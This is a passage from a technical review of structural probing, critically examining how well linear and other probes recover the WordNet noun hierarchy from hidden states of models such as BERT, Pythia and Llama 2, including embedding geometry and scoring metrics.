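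As expected, the contrastive probe ranked direct neighbours better and the distance probe did better on the correlation of distances. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) found the same trade-off for grammar in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*. They kept the form of Hewitt and Manning's probe but fitted B with a loss from the parsing literature, which requires only that the shortest tree joining the words be the correct one. This recovered 11.1 percentage points more of the correct links in English, but the correlation of distances got worse in all nine languages they tested. Their probe had the same number of adjustable parameters as Hewitt and Manning's, so a probe's score depends on the loss used to fit it as well as on what the hidden states contain.

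### Training settings

Orhan and colleagues fitted a separate probe at every layer, since nothing indicates in advance where the hierarchy is clearest. In BERT-large, Limisiewicz and Mareček found that ordinary probes recovered WordNet distances best at layer 6 of 24 and grammatical distances best at layer 17. However, if researchers choose the best of 40 layers and 20 learning rates by the score on the test words, the reported score will be slightly too high. A third set of words, used only for making such choices, would prevent this, but Orhan and colleagues describe only a training set and a test set.

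A noun often consists of several tokens, each with its own hidden state, but the probe takes one vector per noun. Hewitt and Manning averaged the hidden states of a word's pieces and warned that this may understate what BERT represents. Orhan and colleagues averaged them in an analysis of a podcast transcript, though they do not specify the rule for WordNet nouns. The choice matters more for Llama 2 and Pythia, which process text from left to right, than for BERT. In *hunting dog*, the hidden state for *hunting* can't reflect *dog*, so an average mixes a state that covers the full name with one that doesn't. Using only the last token's state would avoid this. Nava and Wyart used only single-token nouns, so they didn't have to combine hidden states.

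Orhan and colleagues fitted the semantic distance probes with these settings:

- **Starting values:** random numbers between −0.00001 and 0.00001 for every entry of B.
- **Batches:** 300 sets of 12 words. A set of 12 has 66 pairs, so each update of B uses 19,800 distances.
- **Training length:** 300 epochs (passes through the training data) for text models and 200 for speech models. The contrastive probe converged more slowly and got 1,000, which was affordable because it does not need every pairwise distance.
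- **Learning rate** (the size of each update): the best of 20 values between 0.0000001 and 0.01, with a separate search for each model and task.

They found that the result was sensitive to the learning rate but much less so to the batch size and starting values. They say that the 20 learning rates they tried were evenly spaced, which would make the two smallest 0.0000001 and about 0.0005. But the best rates they list for text models, 0.00005 for Llama 2 and 0.0000025 for Pythia, fall between those two, so an evenly spaced search would not have tested them. A replication should probably space the values evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that it tests several in this range.

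If the sets of 12 are random, a batch of 19,800 pairs will contain only about one direct link. Putting neighbouring synsets in the same set more often would be a simple way to make the distance probe fit fine detail without changing its loss.

### Should the map be linear?

Hewitt and Manning expected a deep neural network to recover parse trees more accurately than their linear map. They used a linear map to test whether a single geometry for the whole space puts every pair of words at the right distance, which is a stricter claim than that the model has information about grammar.

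Orhan and colleagues give another reason for using a linear probe. A neuron's basic operation is to compute a weighted sum of its inputs, so if a linear map can extract the hierarchy, the next layer could also extract it in one step. A structure that only a deep network can extract might be of no use to the rest of the model.

A probe may also score well by learning the task itself instead of reading information already in the hidden states. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) compares probes trained on real labels with probes trained on random ones, which a probe can learn only by memorising. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were about as accurate as multilayer networks on the real labels but worse at learning the random ones, so their accuracy was better evidence of what the hidden states encode.

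*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argues against preferring simple probes. It defines the goal of probing as measuring mutual information, which is how much a hidden state reduces uncertainty about a label. Every probe gives a lower bound on this quantity and the most accurate probe gives the tightest, so researchers should use the best probe they can build. On this view, there is no difference between learning the task and finding the structure.

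The argument is valid, but it makes the question trivial for WordNet. If every noun has a different hidden state, the hidden state identifies the noun and so contains complete information about its place in the hierarchy. The same would be true if each noun had its own random vector. Pimentel and colleagues accept a similar consequence for grammar. They show that hidden states contain exactly as much grammatical information as the original sentence, and they call for a better definition of how easy information is to extract. *Pareto Probing* (2020), also by Pimentel and colleagues, concedes that accuracy alone reveals nothing about the hidden states and proposes weighing it against the probe's complexity. In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), Zhu and Rudzicz defend the distinction between a rich representation and a probe that has learned the task. They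 also find that the controls proposed by the two sides mostly favour the same probes.

A different objection is that nothing guarantees that a model stores a structure linearly. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, replaced the squared distance with

2 − 2 exp(−‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² / 2σ²)

where σ is a constant. This has as many adjustable parameters as the linear probe, so extra capacity in that sense can't explain a better score. It recovered more grammatical links in all six languages they tested, with a gain of 8.4 percentage points in Tamil. They concluded that BERT encodes at least part of its grammar non-linearly. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, also got better results on BERT with a simpler probe of this type.

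However, the conclusion about BERT doesn't follow. The new distance always rises when the old one does, so for any given B the two put all pairs of words in the same order. The recovered links depend only on that order, so a linear probe with the same B would recover exactly the same links. The new formula does change the fitting, because it levels off at 2 and so gives little weight to differences between distant words. The improvement is therefore evidence for a better loss, much like the gain Hall Maudslay and colleagues got with a parser's loss, and not for a non-linear code.

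A stronger test would use a probe that is actually nonlinear, with the same random controls. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), which studies models trained on formal tasks such as parity, a probe with one hidden layer scored 0.969 in one case, compared with 0.961 for a linear probe, and did slightly worse than the linear probe in others. This may not hold for WordNet, where a low linear score could still mean that the hierarchy is present in a curved form. But *Probing Classifiers* (2021), another survey, notes that in a few studies more complex probes scored higher but showed similar relative trends. If this also holds for the noun hierarchy, comparisons between models and layers are safer than claims about how much of the hierarchy a model contains.

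## What two dimensions keep and what they lose

Orhan and colleagues could not plot 200 dimensions directly, so they also fitted distance probes that map each hidden state to a point on a plane. They used these probes only to make pictures and reported no score for them. The pictures lose most of the hierarchy's detail, but much of that loss comes from using only two dimensions, which could not hold WordNet's hierarchy even if a language model represented it perfectly.

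### Maps of the nouns

In the main picture, Orhan and colleagues plotted each word in the *mammal* category as a point, using hidden states from the language model Pythia-1.4B. Diamonds mark the centroids, or average positions, of categories with more than 50 hyponyms, probably counting everything below a synset and not just the level directly under it. A second drawing shows how WordNet arranges the same categories. They made similar maps from Llama 2 for mammals, feelings, phenomena, times and shapes, and one map of the whole noun graph.

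The researchers were surprised by how well two dimensions worked, especially for small parts of the hierarchy. But they acknowledge that the maps position only the largest categories well, and that smaller categories and exact links need more dimensions.

The maps are weaker evidence than they look, because they show training and test words together, and about four in five nouns are training words. How much this matters depends on whether Orhan and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each subtree, which they do not specify. A hidden state in Pythia-1.4B has 2,048 numbers, so a linear map can send up to 2,048 hidden states to any positions, as long as none is a weighted sum of the others. WordNet has fewer than 1,200 mammal synsets, so a probe fitted only to mammals could in principle put every training mammal in its ideal place on the plane, even if the hidden states were random.

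This worry applies less to the map of all the nouns. That map has about 28,000 training words, and a 2-D probe on Llama 2 has at most 10,240 parameters, so the probe can't place each word freely. For the smaller maps, a plot of only the test words would settle the question.

Plotting centroids also makes the categories look tidier than they are. Averaging 50 scattered points shrinks the scatter by a factor of about seven, so two categories can have clearly separate centroids while their members overlap. The centroid of *carnivore* is a weighted average of the centroids of its subcategories, such as dogs, cats and bears, so it would land among them under any linear map, even a random one. But averaging does not guarantee that the centroid for dogs lies closer to the one for cats than to the one for rodents, so that result would be informative.

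A 2-D distance probe would favour large categories even if the models knew small ones equally well, so we can't conclude from the maps that the models know large categories better. Path distance in a tree counts the categories that contain only one of the two nouns, so a category with half of the nouns adds a link to the distance for half of all pairs, while a category with 20 of the 35,352 nouns does so for about 0.1% of pairs. With only two coordinates, the probe reduces total error most by separating the largest groups. Text may itself favour broad distinctions, as Nava and Wyart argue, but the loss function would be enough to produce the pattern in the maps.

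When Coenen and colleagues drew BERT's parse trees, they found a good way to separate the model's errors from those caused by flattening. They applied a probe with 1,024 output coordinates and projected the result onto the plane. They compared this with projections of an exact embedding of the same tree, an embedding built from random steps, and one with completely random positions. BERT's version looked much like the first two. They also used dotted lines to mark words that were far too close together before the projection. An exact embedding of WordNet, flattened in the same way, would show how much detail to expect from a 2-D map of a perfect model.

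### The UMAP pictures

Orhan and colleagues made another pair of pictures with UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional points on a plane that is designed to keep neighbouring points close together. Unlike a probe, UMAP can bend and tear the space, so it often preserves small clusters well, but the distances between faraway clusters mean little.

The first picture shows the nouns' hidden states in Llama 2 before any probe is applied. The nouns divide only roughly into large categories, with many small clusters in no clear order. For the second picture, Orhan and colleagues applied the 200-D probe before running UMAP, and the nouns form continuous clusters that resemble WordNet's hierarchy. The researchers write that this "unsupervised visualisation" demonstrates that the tree exists only in the subspace of the model's activity found by the probe.

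This seems too strong. Although UMAP had no access to WordNet, the probe's million parameters were fitted to match WordNet distances between training nouns. If most of the plotted nouns are training nouns, some of the order in the second picture may come from memorisation. A picture with only test nouns would help, as would one made with a probe fitted to a shuffled hierarchy. If that probe also produced neat clusters matching the shuffled categories, the original picture would be poor evidence about Llama 2.

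The pictures illustrate why a probe is useful, since most of the hierarchy is not visible in the first picture, which uses the raw distances. But a hierarchy that isn't visible in a UMAP drawing may still exist in the full space. Coenen and colleagues tried UMAP on parse trees and found the results harder to interpret than those of a plain linear projection.

### Why a plane cannot hold the tree

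The probe's squared distance between two nouns should equal the number of links between them. This is impossible on a plane once a noun has three links. If *animal* is a dot on the page, with *dog* one step north and *cat* one step east, the squared distance from dog to cat is 1 + 1 = 2, which is correct. *Horse*, another kind of animal, must also be one step from animal and at a squared distance of 2 from both dog and cat. One step west is right for dog, but it puts horse opposite cat, at a squared distance of 4. One step south causes the same problem with dog. Horse's link must be at right angles to both existing links, so it has to point out of the page.

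Each further link also needs a new direction. Coenen and colleagues constructed an exact embedding for a tree with n nodes that takes n − 1 dimensions, one for each link. They noted that all exact embeddings of a tree have the same shape, so none can use fewer dimensions. If we treat the noun graph as a tree, the 35,352 nouns in WordNet–Nouns need 35,351 dimensions. A hidden state in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 has only 5,120 dimensions, so no linear probe could get all the distances exactly right, even for just the roughly 7,000 test nouns.

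Approximate distances are much cheaper. Suppose we place each noun one random step from its hypernym, with an average squared length of 1, in a space of d dimensions. For two nouns that are m links apart, the squared distance then averages m, with a standard deviation of

m√(2/d)

(Coenen and colleagues print a different formula, but their derivation leads to this one.) In 200 dimensions the standard deviation is 10% of the distance, so nouns ten links apart typically come out between 9 and 11. In two dimensions it is 100%.

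To roughly estimate the effect on a score, suppose path distances average 13 links with a standard deviation of 3. Random steps would give distances that correlate with the true ones at about 0.9 in 200 dimensions and about 0.2 in two. A fitted map should do better than random steps. So a shortage of dimensions explains a lot about the 2-D maps, but it probably isn't the main reason the 200-D probe reaches only about 0.4.

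A plane also limits how many links each noun can have in the recovered tree. This matters even if exact distances don't, and each noun only has to end up next to its hypernym. The usual way to turn distances back into a tree is to draw the minimum spanning tree, which joins all the points with the smallest total length of links. Orhan and colleagues did this for parse trees. In a plane, a point in a minimum spanning tree can have at most six links.

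In two dimensions, the shortest tree connecting a set of words can link each word to at most six others. If *dog* is in the middle of a page with seven breeds evenly spaced around it on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring breeds are only 0.87 apart, closer to each other than to *dog*. Replacing one breed's link to *dog* with a link to a neighbouring breed would therefore shorten the tree. The same is true whenever two links meet at less than 60 degrees, and at most six angles of 60 degrees or more fit around a point.

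In WordNet 3.0, *dog* has two hypernyms and 18 direct hyponyms, including *poodle*, *corgi* and *hunting dog*. A plane can preserve at most six of these 20 links, however the positions are chosen, so the limit also applies to a contrastive probe. It matters less for grammar, because few words in a sentence have more than six grammatical links. Orhan and colleagues' 2-D probe recovered parse trees from a speech model's hidden states. The trees closely matched the correct ones for simple sentences but were less accurate for complex ones.

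This second limit rises quickly as dimensions are added, from 12 links in three dimensions to 240 in eight, and in 200 dimensions it is far too high to matter. A 200-dimensional probe may therefore recover many direct links even though it can't reproduce all the distances.

### How many dimensions the hierarchy takes up in BERT

Limisiewicz and Mareček measured how recovery in BERT-large changes with the number of dimensions, which in their orthogonal probe is the number of nonzero multipliers in the scaling vector. They fitted each structure separately, so the counts differ from those they got by fitting several structures together. To shrink the probe further, they added a penalty on the total size of the multipliers, which pushes more of them to zero.

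| What the probe predicts | Coordinates used | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet distance | 263 | 0.805 |
| WordNet distance | 92 | 0.792 |
| WordNet distance | 60 | 0.756 |
| WordNet distance | 52 | 0.737 |
| WordNet depth | 19 | 0.884 |
| WordNet depth | 11 | 0.852 |
| WordNet depth | 10 | 0.836 |

Cutting the number of coordinates from 263 to 92 barely reduces the probe's performance, which then declines gradually as more are removed. Limisiewicz and Mareček also removed random coordinates without refitting the probe. When they removed half, the correlation for WordNet distance fell from 0.805 to 0.722. The correlation for a word's position in the sentence fell further, from 0.983 to 0.526, because BERT concentrates that information in a few coordinates. WordNet distance is spread over many coordinates, none of which seems essential.

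The WordNet hierarchy also takes more coordinates to recover than grammar does. With 14 coordinates, the probe for distances in parse trees reached 0.746, about as good as the WordNet probe with 52. These figures aren't directly comparable with Orhan and colleagues' 0.4, because Limisiewicz and Mareček compared only words from the same sentence. They also didn't go below 52 coordinates for WordNet distance, so their table has no score for two dimensions.

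Roughly twenty dimensions of BERT's space are enough to predict depth accurately, but distance needs more. The best score for distance took 263 coordinates, and even the much weaker score of 0.737 took 52. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) describe these results incorrectly in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, where they write that roughly twenty dimensions are enough to predict both accurately.

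Depth contains far less information than the hierarchy. A breed of dog and a type of chair can have the same depth, in which case a depth probe isn't trained to tell them apart. To recover the tree, a probe needs to capture both a noun's branch and its depth.

Scores by number of dimensions are also hard to interpret without the same scores for random maps. In a related experiment, Coenen and colleagues used BERT-base, a smaller version of BERT, to identify which sense of an ambiguous word a sentence used. They got 71.2% right after a fitted linear map to 128 coordinates and 69.6% after a random one. With 16 coordinates, the figures were 65.3% and 61.0%. Random maps preserve distances fairly well when they have enough output coordinates, so the fitting added little. WordNet is a different task, and fitting may well matter more there, as the UMAP pictures suggest.

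### Curved space and spacetime

Other researchers have stored WordNet's hierarchy in very few dimensions, which may seem to contradict all this. They did it by changing the geometry.

If the root of a tree has four children and every other node has three, the tenth level has 78,732 nodes. On a flat page, a circle of radius 10 is only ten times as long as a circle of radius 1, so the lower levels get crowded. In the hyperbolic plane, the larger circle is more than 9,000 times as long. As Nickel and Kiela explain, this leaves enough room to place each level of the tree on its own circle.

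Their Poincaré embeddings put every noun inside a ball of radius 1 and define the distance between points u and v as

arcosh( 1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)) )

The denominator gets small near the edge, so distances there become large. The centre and a point 0.1 away on the page are 0.2 apart in hyperbolic distance. Two points at radius 0.95 that are also 0.1 apart on the page are 1.8 apart in hyperbolic distance. General nouns can sit near the centre, fairly close to everything, while specific nouns near the edge can be far from one another.

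Nickel and Kiela scored their embeddings by mean average precision, which measures how near the top each noun's true relatives appear when the other nouns are ranked by distance from it. A perfect score is 1. Hyperbolic embeddings scored 0.823 with five dimensions and 0.87 with 200, while flat embeddings scored 0.024 and 0.168.

The flat scores turned out to be much too low. *Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph* (Bansal and Benton, 2021) tried to reproduce the experiment and found that flat embeddings do at least as well as hyperbolic ones once they have 50 dimensions. Hyperbolic embeddings therefore have an advantage only in very low dimensions. *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (2025) represented each concept by a subspace instead of a point. Subspaces of a 64- or 128-dimensional space reconstructed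 WordNet better than 10-dimensional hyperbolic embeddings did.

Hyperbolic space can even represent the nouns well in two dimensions. De Sa, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings*, placed them in the hyperbolic plane by a direct construction, without any training, and reached a mean average precision of 0.989. The construction uses fewer dimensions by storing more information in each coordinate, so it needs high numerical precision. In Nickel and Kiela's ball, a point at a hyperbolic distance of 40 from the centre has a radius whose first 17 decimals are all nines. Ordinary 64-bit numbers hold about 16 digits, so they can't distinguish it from the edge.

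Anabalón, Garcés and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Meaning*, represented each noun as an event in the spacetime of special relativity, with two coordinates in space and one in time. If X is a kind of Y, then X must happen late enough for a light signal from Y to reach it. The algorithm starts with random positions in space and every time set to zero, then adjusts the times until all the pairs satisfy this rule. Suppose that *animal* is at time 0 and *dog* is 0.5 away in space. With the speed of light set to 1, *dog* must happen after time 0.5, so the algorithm moves it to just after that.

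To look up a noun's hypernym, one picks, from the events whose light could have reached the noun, the one with the smallest spacetime interval, which is close to zero when the signal would have to travel at almost the speed of light. This gives the right answer for about 90% of nouns, and Anabalón and colleagues corrected the rest by moving misplaced nouns. They had chosen a single route to the root for each noun, and the final embedding reproduces the resulting hierarchy of 82,115 nouns exactly. They also embedded the 1,182 mammals exactly, keeping both routes where a noun has two.

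Their suggestion that this reveals something about the geometry of concepts is doubtful, because the positions in space start out random and the main algorithm never changes them. The word "dog" may therefore lie right beside "river". The method should work just as well on a hierarchy with all its words shuffled, so its success shows that three coordinates can encode a tree, but nothing about the particular concepts in it.

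These embeddings were all trained on WordNet's own links, so they show how compactly a known hierarchy can be represented, not how a language model stores it. *What Survives Composition?* (2026), a survey of hyperbolic networks, makes the same distinction. Embeddings learned from word co-occurrences, by contrast, can show how much of the hierarchy is present in the way people use words.

There are also practical reasons to doubt that a language model uses such a code. Models usually run on 16-bit numbers, which hold about three significant digits, so they can't store the many digits per coordinate that the hyperbolic plane relies on. They also have thousands of coordinates, so they don't need such extreme compression. A model might still use a mildly curved arrangement in many dimensions, and a linear probe with flat distances could miss part of it.

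### Are raw hidden states tree-like?

Distances can be tested for tree-like structure without choosing a tree in advance. Any four points can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of two distances, one within each pair. In a tree, the two largest sums are always equal. For *dog*, *poodle*, *cat* and *horse*, with poodle below dog and the other three directly below animal, the sums are 3, 5 and 5. For the corners of a square with sides of length 1, they are 2, 2 and 2.83. Half the gap between the two largest sums, called Gromov hyperbolicity, measures how far the four points are from fitting on a tree.

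Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, applied this test to ten openly available models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They gave the models prompts about mathematics, code, pronouns and common misconceptions. For each prompt and layer, they ran the test on 2,000 sampled sets of four tokens and divided the result by the largest distance between any two tokens. Middle layers were the least tree-like, and final layers were usually much more tree-like. The results depended on a model's family and specialisation, but little on its size. For example, code prompts became far more tree-like in a version of Qwen trained for programming.

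The exact values are hard to trust because many of those for middle layers are close to 1, but the formula Yang and colleagues published cannot give a value above 0.5. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the pattern across layers is safer to cite than the values, though it is also provisional.

The study doesn't test whether activations encode the WordNet hierarchy. It measures distances between all the tokens of a prompt, including punctuation and words like *the*, and any tree would count, whether it came from grammar, the layout of a program or something else. The distances also use every coordinate of the hidden state equally. Nouns could form a perfect tree in 200 dimensions and the hidden states could still look unlike a tree overall, because the other few thousand dimensions contain different information. This may explain why Orhan and colleagues' 200-dimensional probe does best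 in the middle layers, which Yang and colleagues found least tree-like, although the two studies used different models.

The test also uses plain distances, while structural probes use squared distances to recover trees. If four nouns form a chain, each a kind of the one before, a structural probe should place them with every link at right angles to the others. The plain distances are then 1, √2 or √3, and the two largest sums are 2.83 and 2.73. An arrangement that matches the hierarchy perfectly by a probe's standard would therefore fall slightly short of a perfect result on this test.

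## Scoring how well the tree is recovered

A fitted probe gives a distance for every pair of test nouns. Researchers can correlate these distances with WordNet's, or build a tree from them and count its correct links. They can also check how near each noun lies to its true neighbours, or whether its nearest nouns belong to the same categories. A probe can do very well on one of these measures and fail almost completely on another. The main score Orhan and colleagues report is a correlation over pairs of nouns, which hardly depends on individual links.

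### A high correlation without a tree

Suppose a small hierarchy divides living things into animals and plants, animals into dogs and cats, and plants into trees and flowers. Each of the last four groups has two members: poodle and beagle, tabby and Siamese, oak and maple, rose and tulip. These eight leaves form 28 pairs. Four pairs, such as poodle and beagle, are two links apart. Eight, such as poodle and tabby, are four links apart, and the other 16, such as poodle and oak, are six links apart.

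A probe that captures only the top split puts any two animals or any two plants at distance 1, and any animal and plant at distance 2. To compute the Spearman correlation, we rank the 28 pairs by distance and give tied pairs their average rank. In the true hierarchy, sibling pairs get a rank of 2.5, cousin pairs 8.5 and animal-plant pairs 20.5. The probe gives sibling and cousin pairs a shared rank of 6.5 and animal-plant pairs a rank of 20.5. The correlation between these ranks is 0.97, although the probe puts the poodle as far from its sibling, the beagle, as from its cousin, the tabby.

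Two other probes show how little the correlation depends on siblings:

| What the probe captures | Spearman correlation | Leaves closest to their true sibling |
|---|---|---|
| Only the split between animals and plants | 0.97 | none clearly (three-way ties) |
| The same split, but with every leaf paired with a cousin | 0.90 | 0 of 8 |
| Only the four sibling pairs | 0.68 | 8 of 8 |

The second probe puts poodle next to tabby and beagle next to Siamese, and makes the same kind of mistake among the plants. It scores 0.90 even though it gets every sibling pair wrong. The third probe gets every sibling pair right but puts all the other pairs at the same distance, and it scores much lower. Deeper trees have the same problem. A probe that captures only the top split of a binary tree scores at least 0.93 on the leaves, however many levels the tree has.

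This failure is plausible. Nava and Wyart found that the main directions of variation in word2vec vectors separate broad branches first and finer ones later, so a probe that picks up only the strongest directions would have this weakness.

### Depth without branches

The eight leaves all have the same depth, so they don't show another way a probe can get a good correlation. If two nouns share no hypernym below the root, the path between them goes through the root, and its length is the sum of their depths. Many pairs of nouns in WordNet meet at or near the root. A probe could therefore predict much of the variation in path distance from how specific each noun is, without any information about its branch.

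A distance probe can do this quite easily. If it maps each noun in a direction perpendicular to all the others, with a squared length equal to the noun's depth, then the squared distance between any two nouns is the sum of their depths. In the full version of the small hierarchy, with all 15 nodes from *living thing* down to the leaves, such a probe gets a Spearman correlation of 0.57, even though it places *poodle* as far from *beagle* as from *oak*.

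Hidden states can encode depth more clearly than distance. Dawes and colleagues probed Qwen-based models on questions about trees from HiBench, a collection of hierarchical tasks, and found a best correlation of 0.91 for depth but only 0.37 for distance. For WordNet, it would be useful to compare pairs whose nouns have the same depths, or to report how well the sum of the depths alone predicts the distances.

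### 625 million pairs

WordNet–Nouns has 35,352 synsets, which form

35,352 × 35,351 / 2 ≈ 625 million pairs.

If the synsets formed a single tree, it would have 35,351 links, so about one pair of synsets in 17,700 would be linked. The true share is probably lower, because the filters removed many synsets and left some of the others without their hypernyms.

With so few links, the correlation doesn't show whether a probe recovers them. A probe that got every other distance right but put each noun as far as possible from its own hypernyms and hyponyms would still score above 0.999. A probe that put every linked pair close together and all other pairs at one larger distance would score only about 0.01, although anyone could read the whole hierarchy off its output.

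Links affect the correlation far more for sentence grammar than for WordNet. In a 20-word sentence, 19 of the 190 word pairs are links, or one in ten. This is one reason the same correlation means different things for the two.

### Counting correct links

Researchers count correct links by building the minimum spanning tree, which joins all the words with the smallest total length of links. The score is the share of true links that this tree contains, regardless of their direction. Grammar researchers call it the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS).

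Unlike the correlation, this score depends only on local structure. A probe that assigned just two distances, a short one between linked nouns and a long one between all other pairs, would recover every link in a true tree. Hall Maudslay and colleagues used this point to explain why their parser, a probe fitted to recover links, could beat the ordinary structural probe on links but lose on correlation. They tentatively recommend counting links, and argue that anyone who proposes a new measure should show why it is worth using.

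They also drew the spanning tree first, counted the links between each pair of words in it, and correlated those counts with the true distances. This reduced the gap in correlation between the two probes to an average of 0.0006 across nine languages. Much of the parser's apparent weakness had come from reading its raw output as distances. The same conversion would be risky for WordNet, though, because one wrong link near the top of the tree can move thousands of nouns to the wrong branch.

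Counting links has a different weakness, which is that it ignores the size of an error. If the spanning tree joins *poodle* to *cat* instead of *dog*, the score drops by the same amount as if it had joined *poodle* to *river*. An overall percentage can also hide large differences between kinds of link, so *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) also scores individual grammatical relations, from a set of 42. WordNet's hierarchy has only one relation, but one could split the score by depth or category to see, for example, whether links between plants are harder to recover than links between tools.

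For a fair test on held-out nouns, it would be better to draw the tree over all the nouns and count only links that involve at least one test noun. If a fifth of the nouns are test nouns, only about 4% of links, or roughly 1,400, have both ends in the test set. A spanning tree over just the 7,070 or so test nouns has about 7,069 links, so even a perfect probe could get no more than 20% of them right. Orhan and colleagues used UUAS only for grammar and scored WordNet links by ranks.

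### Ranking the true neighbours

A noun's rank score is the average position of the nouns directly linked to it when all other nouns are sorted by probe distance from it, nearest first. The score for the whole probe is the median of these averages, and lower is better. If *poodle* is linked only to *dog*, and 49 other nouns lie closer to *poodle* than *dog* does, *poodle* gets a rank of 50.

One advantage of the rank score over link counting is that it penalizes a near miss less than a large error. But even a perfect probe doesn't get a rank of 1 for every noun. *Dog* has 20 direct links in WordNet, and if they fill the first 20 positions, their average rank is 10.5. Most WordNet nouns have one hypernym and no hyponyms, so the median score mainly reflects whether these nouns lie close to their hypernyms. A probe could place the upper levels of the hierarchy at random without changing the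 median much.

If a probe sorted 35,352 nouns at random, the typical rank would be about 17,700. The scale in the plots by Orhan and colleagues goes up to 17,500, but a rank among only the test nouns could not exceed about 7,070. This suggests that they ranked all the nouns together. If so, the rank scores include nouns used to fit the probe and may be too optimistic.

They present the ranks only as curves. For the distance probe on a Pythia model during training, the scale runs from 2,000 to 12,000. A rank near 2,000 would put a noun's true neighbours among the closest 6% of all nouns, which is much better than chance but far too imprecise to identify the right link. *Poodle* could have such a rank if the probe grouped it with the other animals but put them in no particular order.

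### Checking the categories

The fourth measure asks whether nouns from the same category lie together. For a category such as *mammal*, a program looks at the five nearest neighbours of each noun and classifies the noun as a mammal if at least three of them are mammals. The result is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of nouns classified as mammals that really are mammals) and recall (the share of mammals that the program finds):

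F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a category has 100 nouns and the program assigns 80 nouns to it, 60 of them correctly, then precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6 and F1 is 0.67.

Orhan and colleagues calculated this score for each category separately and found that it improved with model size. Separate scores can show that a probe recovers animals well and feelings badly, which a single score over all nouns can't. But a high score for a large category doesn't show that the category forms one region. In the small hierarchy above, the probe that captured only sibling pairs would classify every animal and plant correctly if the program used one neighbour instead of five. The poodle's nearest neighbour is the beagle, which is an animal, so the program would classify the poodle as an animal even if the dogs were no closer to the cats than to the flowers.

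Category size also affects the score. A category with fewer than four nouns always gets zero, because none of its members can have three neighbours from the same category. For a category that contains half of all nouns, answering yes every time gives an F1 of 0.67. The root, *entity*, always gets a perfect score because it contains every noun. Comparing F1 between large and small categories therefore requires a baseline for each size.

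None of the four measures tests which of two linked nouns is the hypernym. A classifier of noun pairs can test this directly, and its answers can be checked to see whether they form a consistent hierarchy. Cao and colleagues describe a classifier that Lin and Ng (2022) used to study BERT. When it correctly recognised both steps in a chain, such as poodle to dog and dog to animal, it also recognised the indirect pair, poodle to animal, about 80% of the time. Cao and colleagues caution that the training data for such classifiers included indirect pairs, which makes this consistency easier to learn.

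### The scores for Pythia and Llama 2

Orhan and colleagues fitted a 200-dimensional distance probe at each layer of seven text models. These are the best semantic scores for each model, measured on held-out nouns:

| Model | Parameters | Best semantic score |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million | 0.118 |
| Pythia | 160 million | 0.166 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 0.22 |
| Pythia | 1 billion | 0.27 |
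| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 0.42 |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 0.415 |

Speech models did worse, with a maximum of about 0.15.

Within the Pythia family, whose models all learned from the same text, the score rises by about 0.04 each time the number of parameters doubles. Continuing this trend would give about 0.38 at 7 billion parameters and 0.42 at 13 billion. The larger Llama 2 model is almost exactly on this trend, and the smaller one is above it. Orhan and colleagues describe the scores as levelling off at Llama 2's 7 billion parameters, but two models that learned from different text than Pythia are too few to establish a plateau, and the difference of 0.005 between them is too small to interpret without an error estimate.

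Some of the growth may come from the probe having more parameters for models with longer hidden states. Hidden states have 512 numbers in the smallest Pythia model and 2,048 in the largest, so a 200-dimensional probe has four times as many parameters for the largest. This can't explain all of the growth, since the score still rises from 0.27 to 0.29 between the two largest Pythia models, whose hidden states have the same length.

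**Layers.** In every model, the score rises from the first layers to a peak and then falls. Orhan and colleagues conclude that the initial token vectors are not enough, and that the model needs several steps to combine them and place the noun among related ones. The peak is broad in the larger Llama 2 model, where at least 34 of the 40 layers score above 80% of the maximum. The early rise may partly reflect joining tokens into a word, which any model must do before it can represent the word's meaning. Scoring only single-token nouns would show how much of the rise remains without this step.

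**Training.** Pythia's score grows as the model learns from more text. The speech models' scores rise sooner but then level off.

### Spearman or Pearson, and over which pairs?

The same study labels the semantic score a Spearman correlation in its methods section but a Pearson correlation in the appendix's table of scores. The table's figures match those in the main text, so one of the labels is probably wrong. Pearson's coefficient measures how close two sets of numbers come to a straight-line relation, while Spearman's uses only their order. For the probe that captured only the split between animals and plants, Pearson's coefficient is 0.91 and Spearman's is 0.97. The choice of coefficient probably doesn't change the broad result, but a replication that used the wrong one might show a small difference that isn't real.

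It is also unclear which pairs the score covers. For grammar, Hewitt and Manning correlated each word's distances to the other words in its sentence, averaged the results for sentences of the same length, then averaged over lengths from 5 to 50 words. WordNet has no sentences, and Orhan and colleagues specify only that they scored test nouns. They may have pooled all roughly 25 million test pairs, or averaged over sets of 12 nouns like the ones they used for fitting.

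For random sets, these two methods should give similar averages. Only about one in 270 random sets of 12 nouns would contain a direct link, so neither method tests whether the probe recovers direct links. Computing a separate correlation for each noun and averaging them could change the score more. Deep nouns tend to be far from other nouns, and a probe that captures this gets a higher pooled score but not higher correlations for individual nouns.

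### The distance probe and the contrastive probe

The contrastive probe that Orhan and colleagues fitted ranks true neighbours better than the distance probe but has a lower correlation, and it still doesn't recover the tree. The scale for its ranks runs from about 100 to 10,000, which suggests that even in the best case dozens of unrelated nouns typically rank above the true neighbours. That would still be a large gain over ranks in the thousands, and the improvement shows that hidden states contain more local structure than the distance probe extracts.

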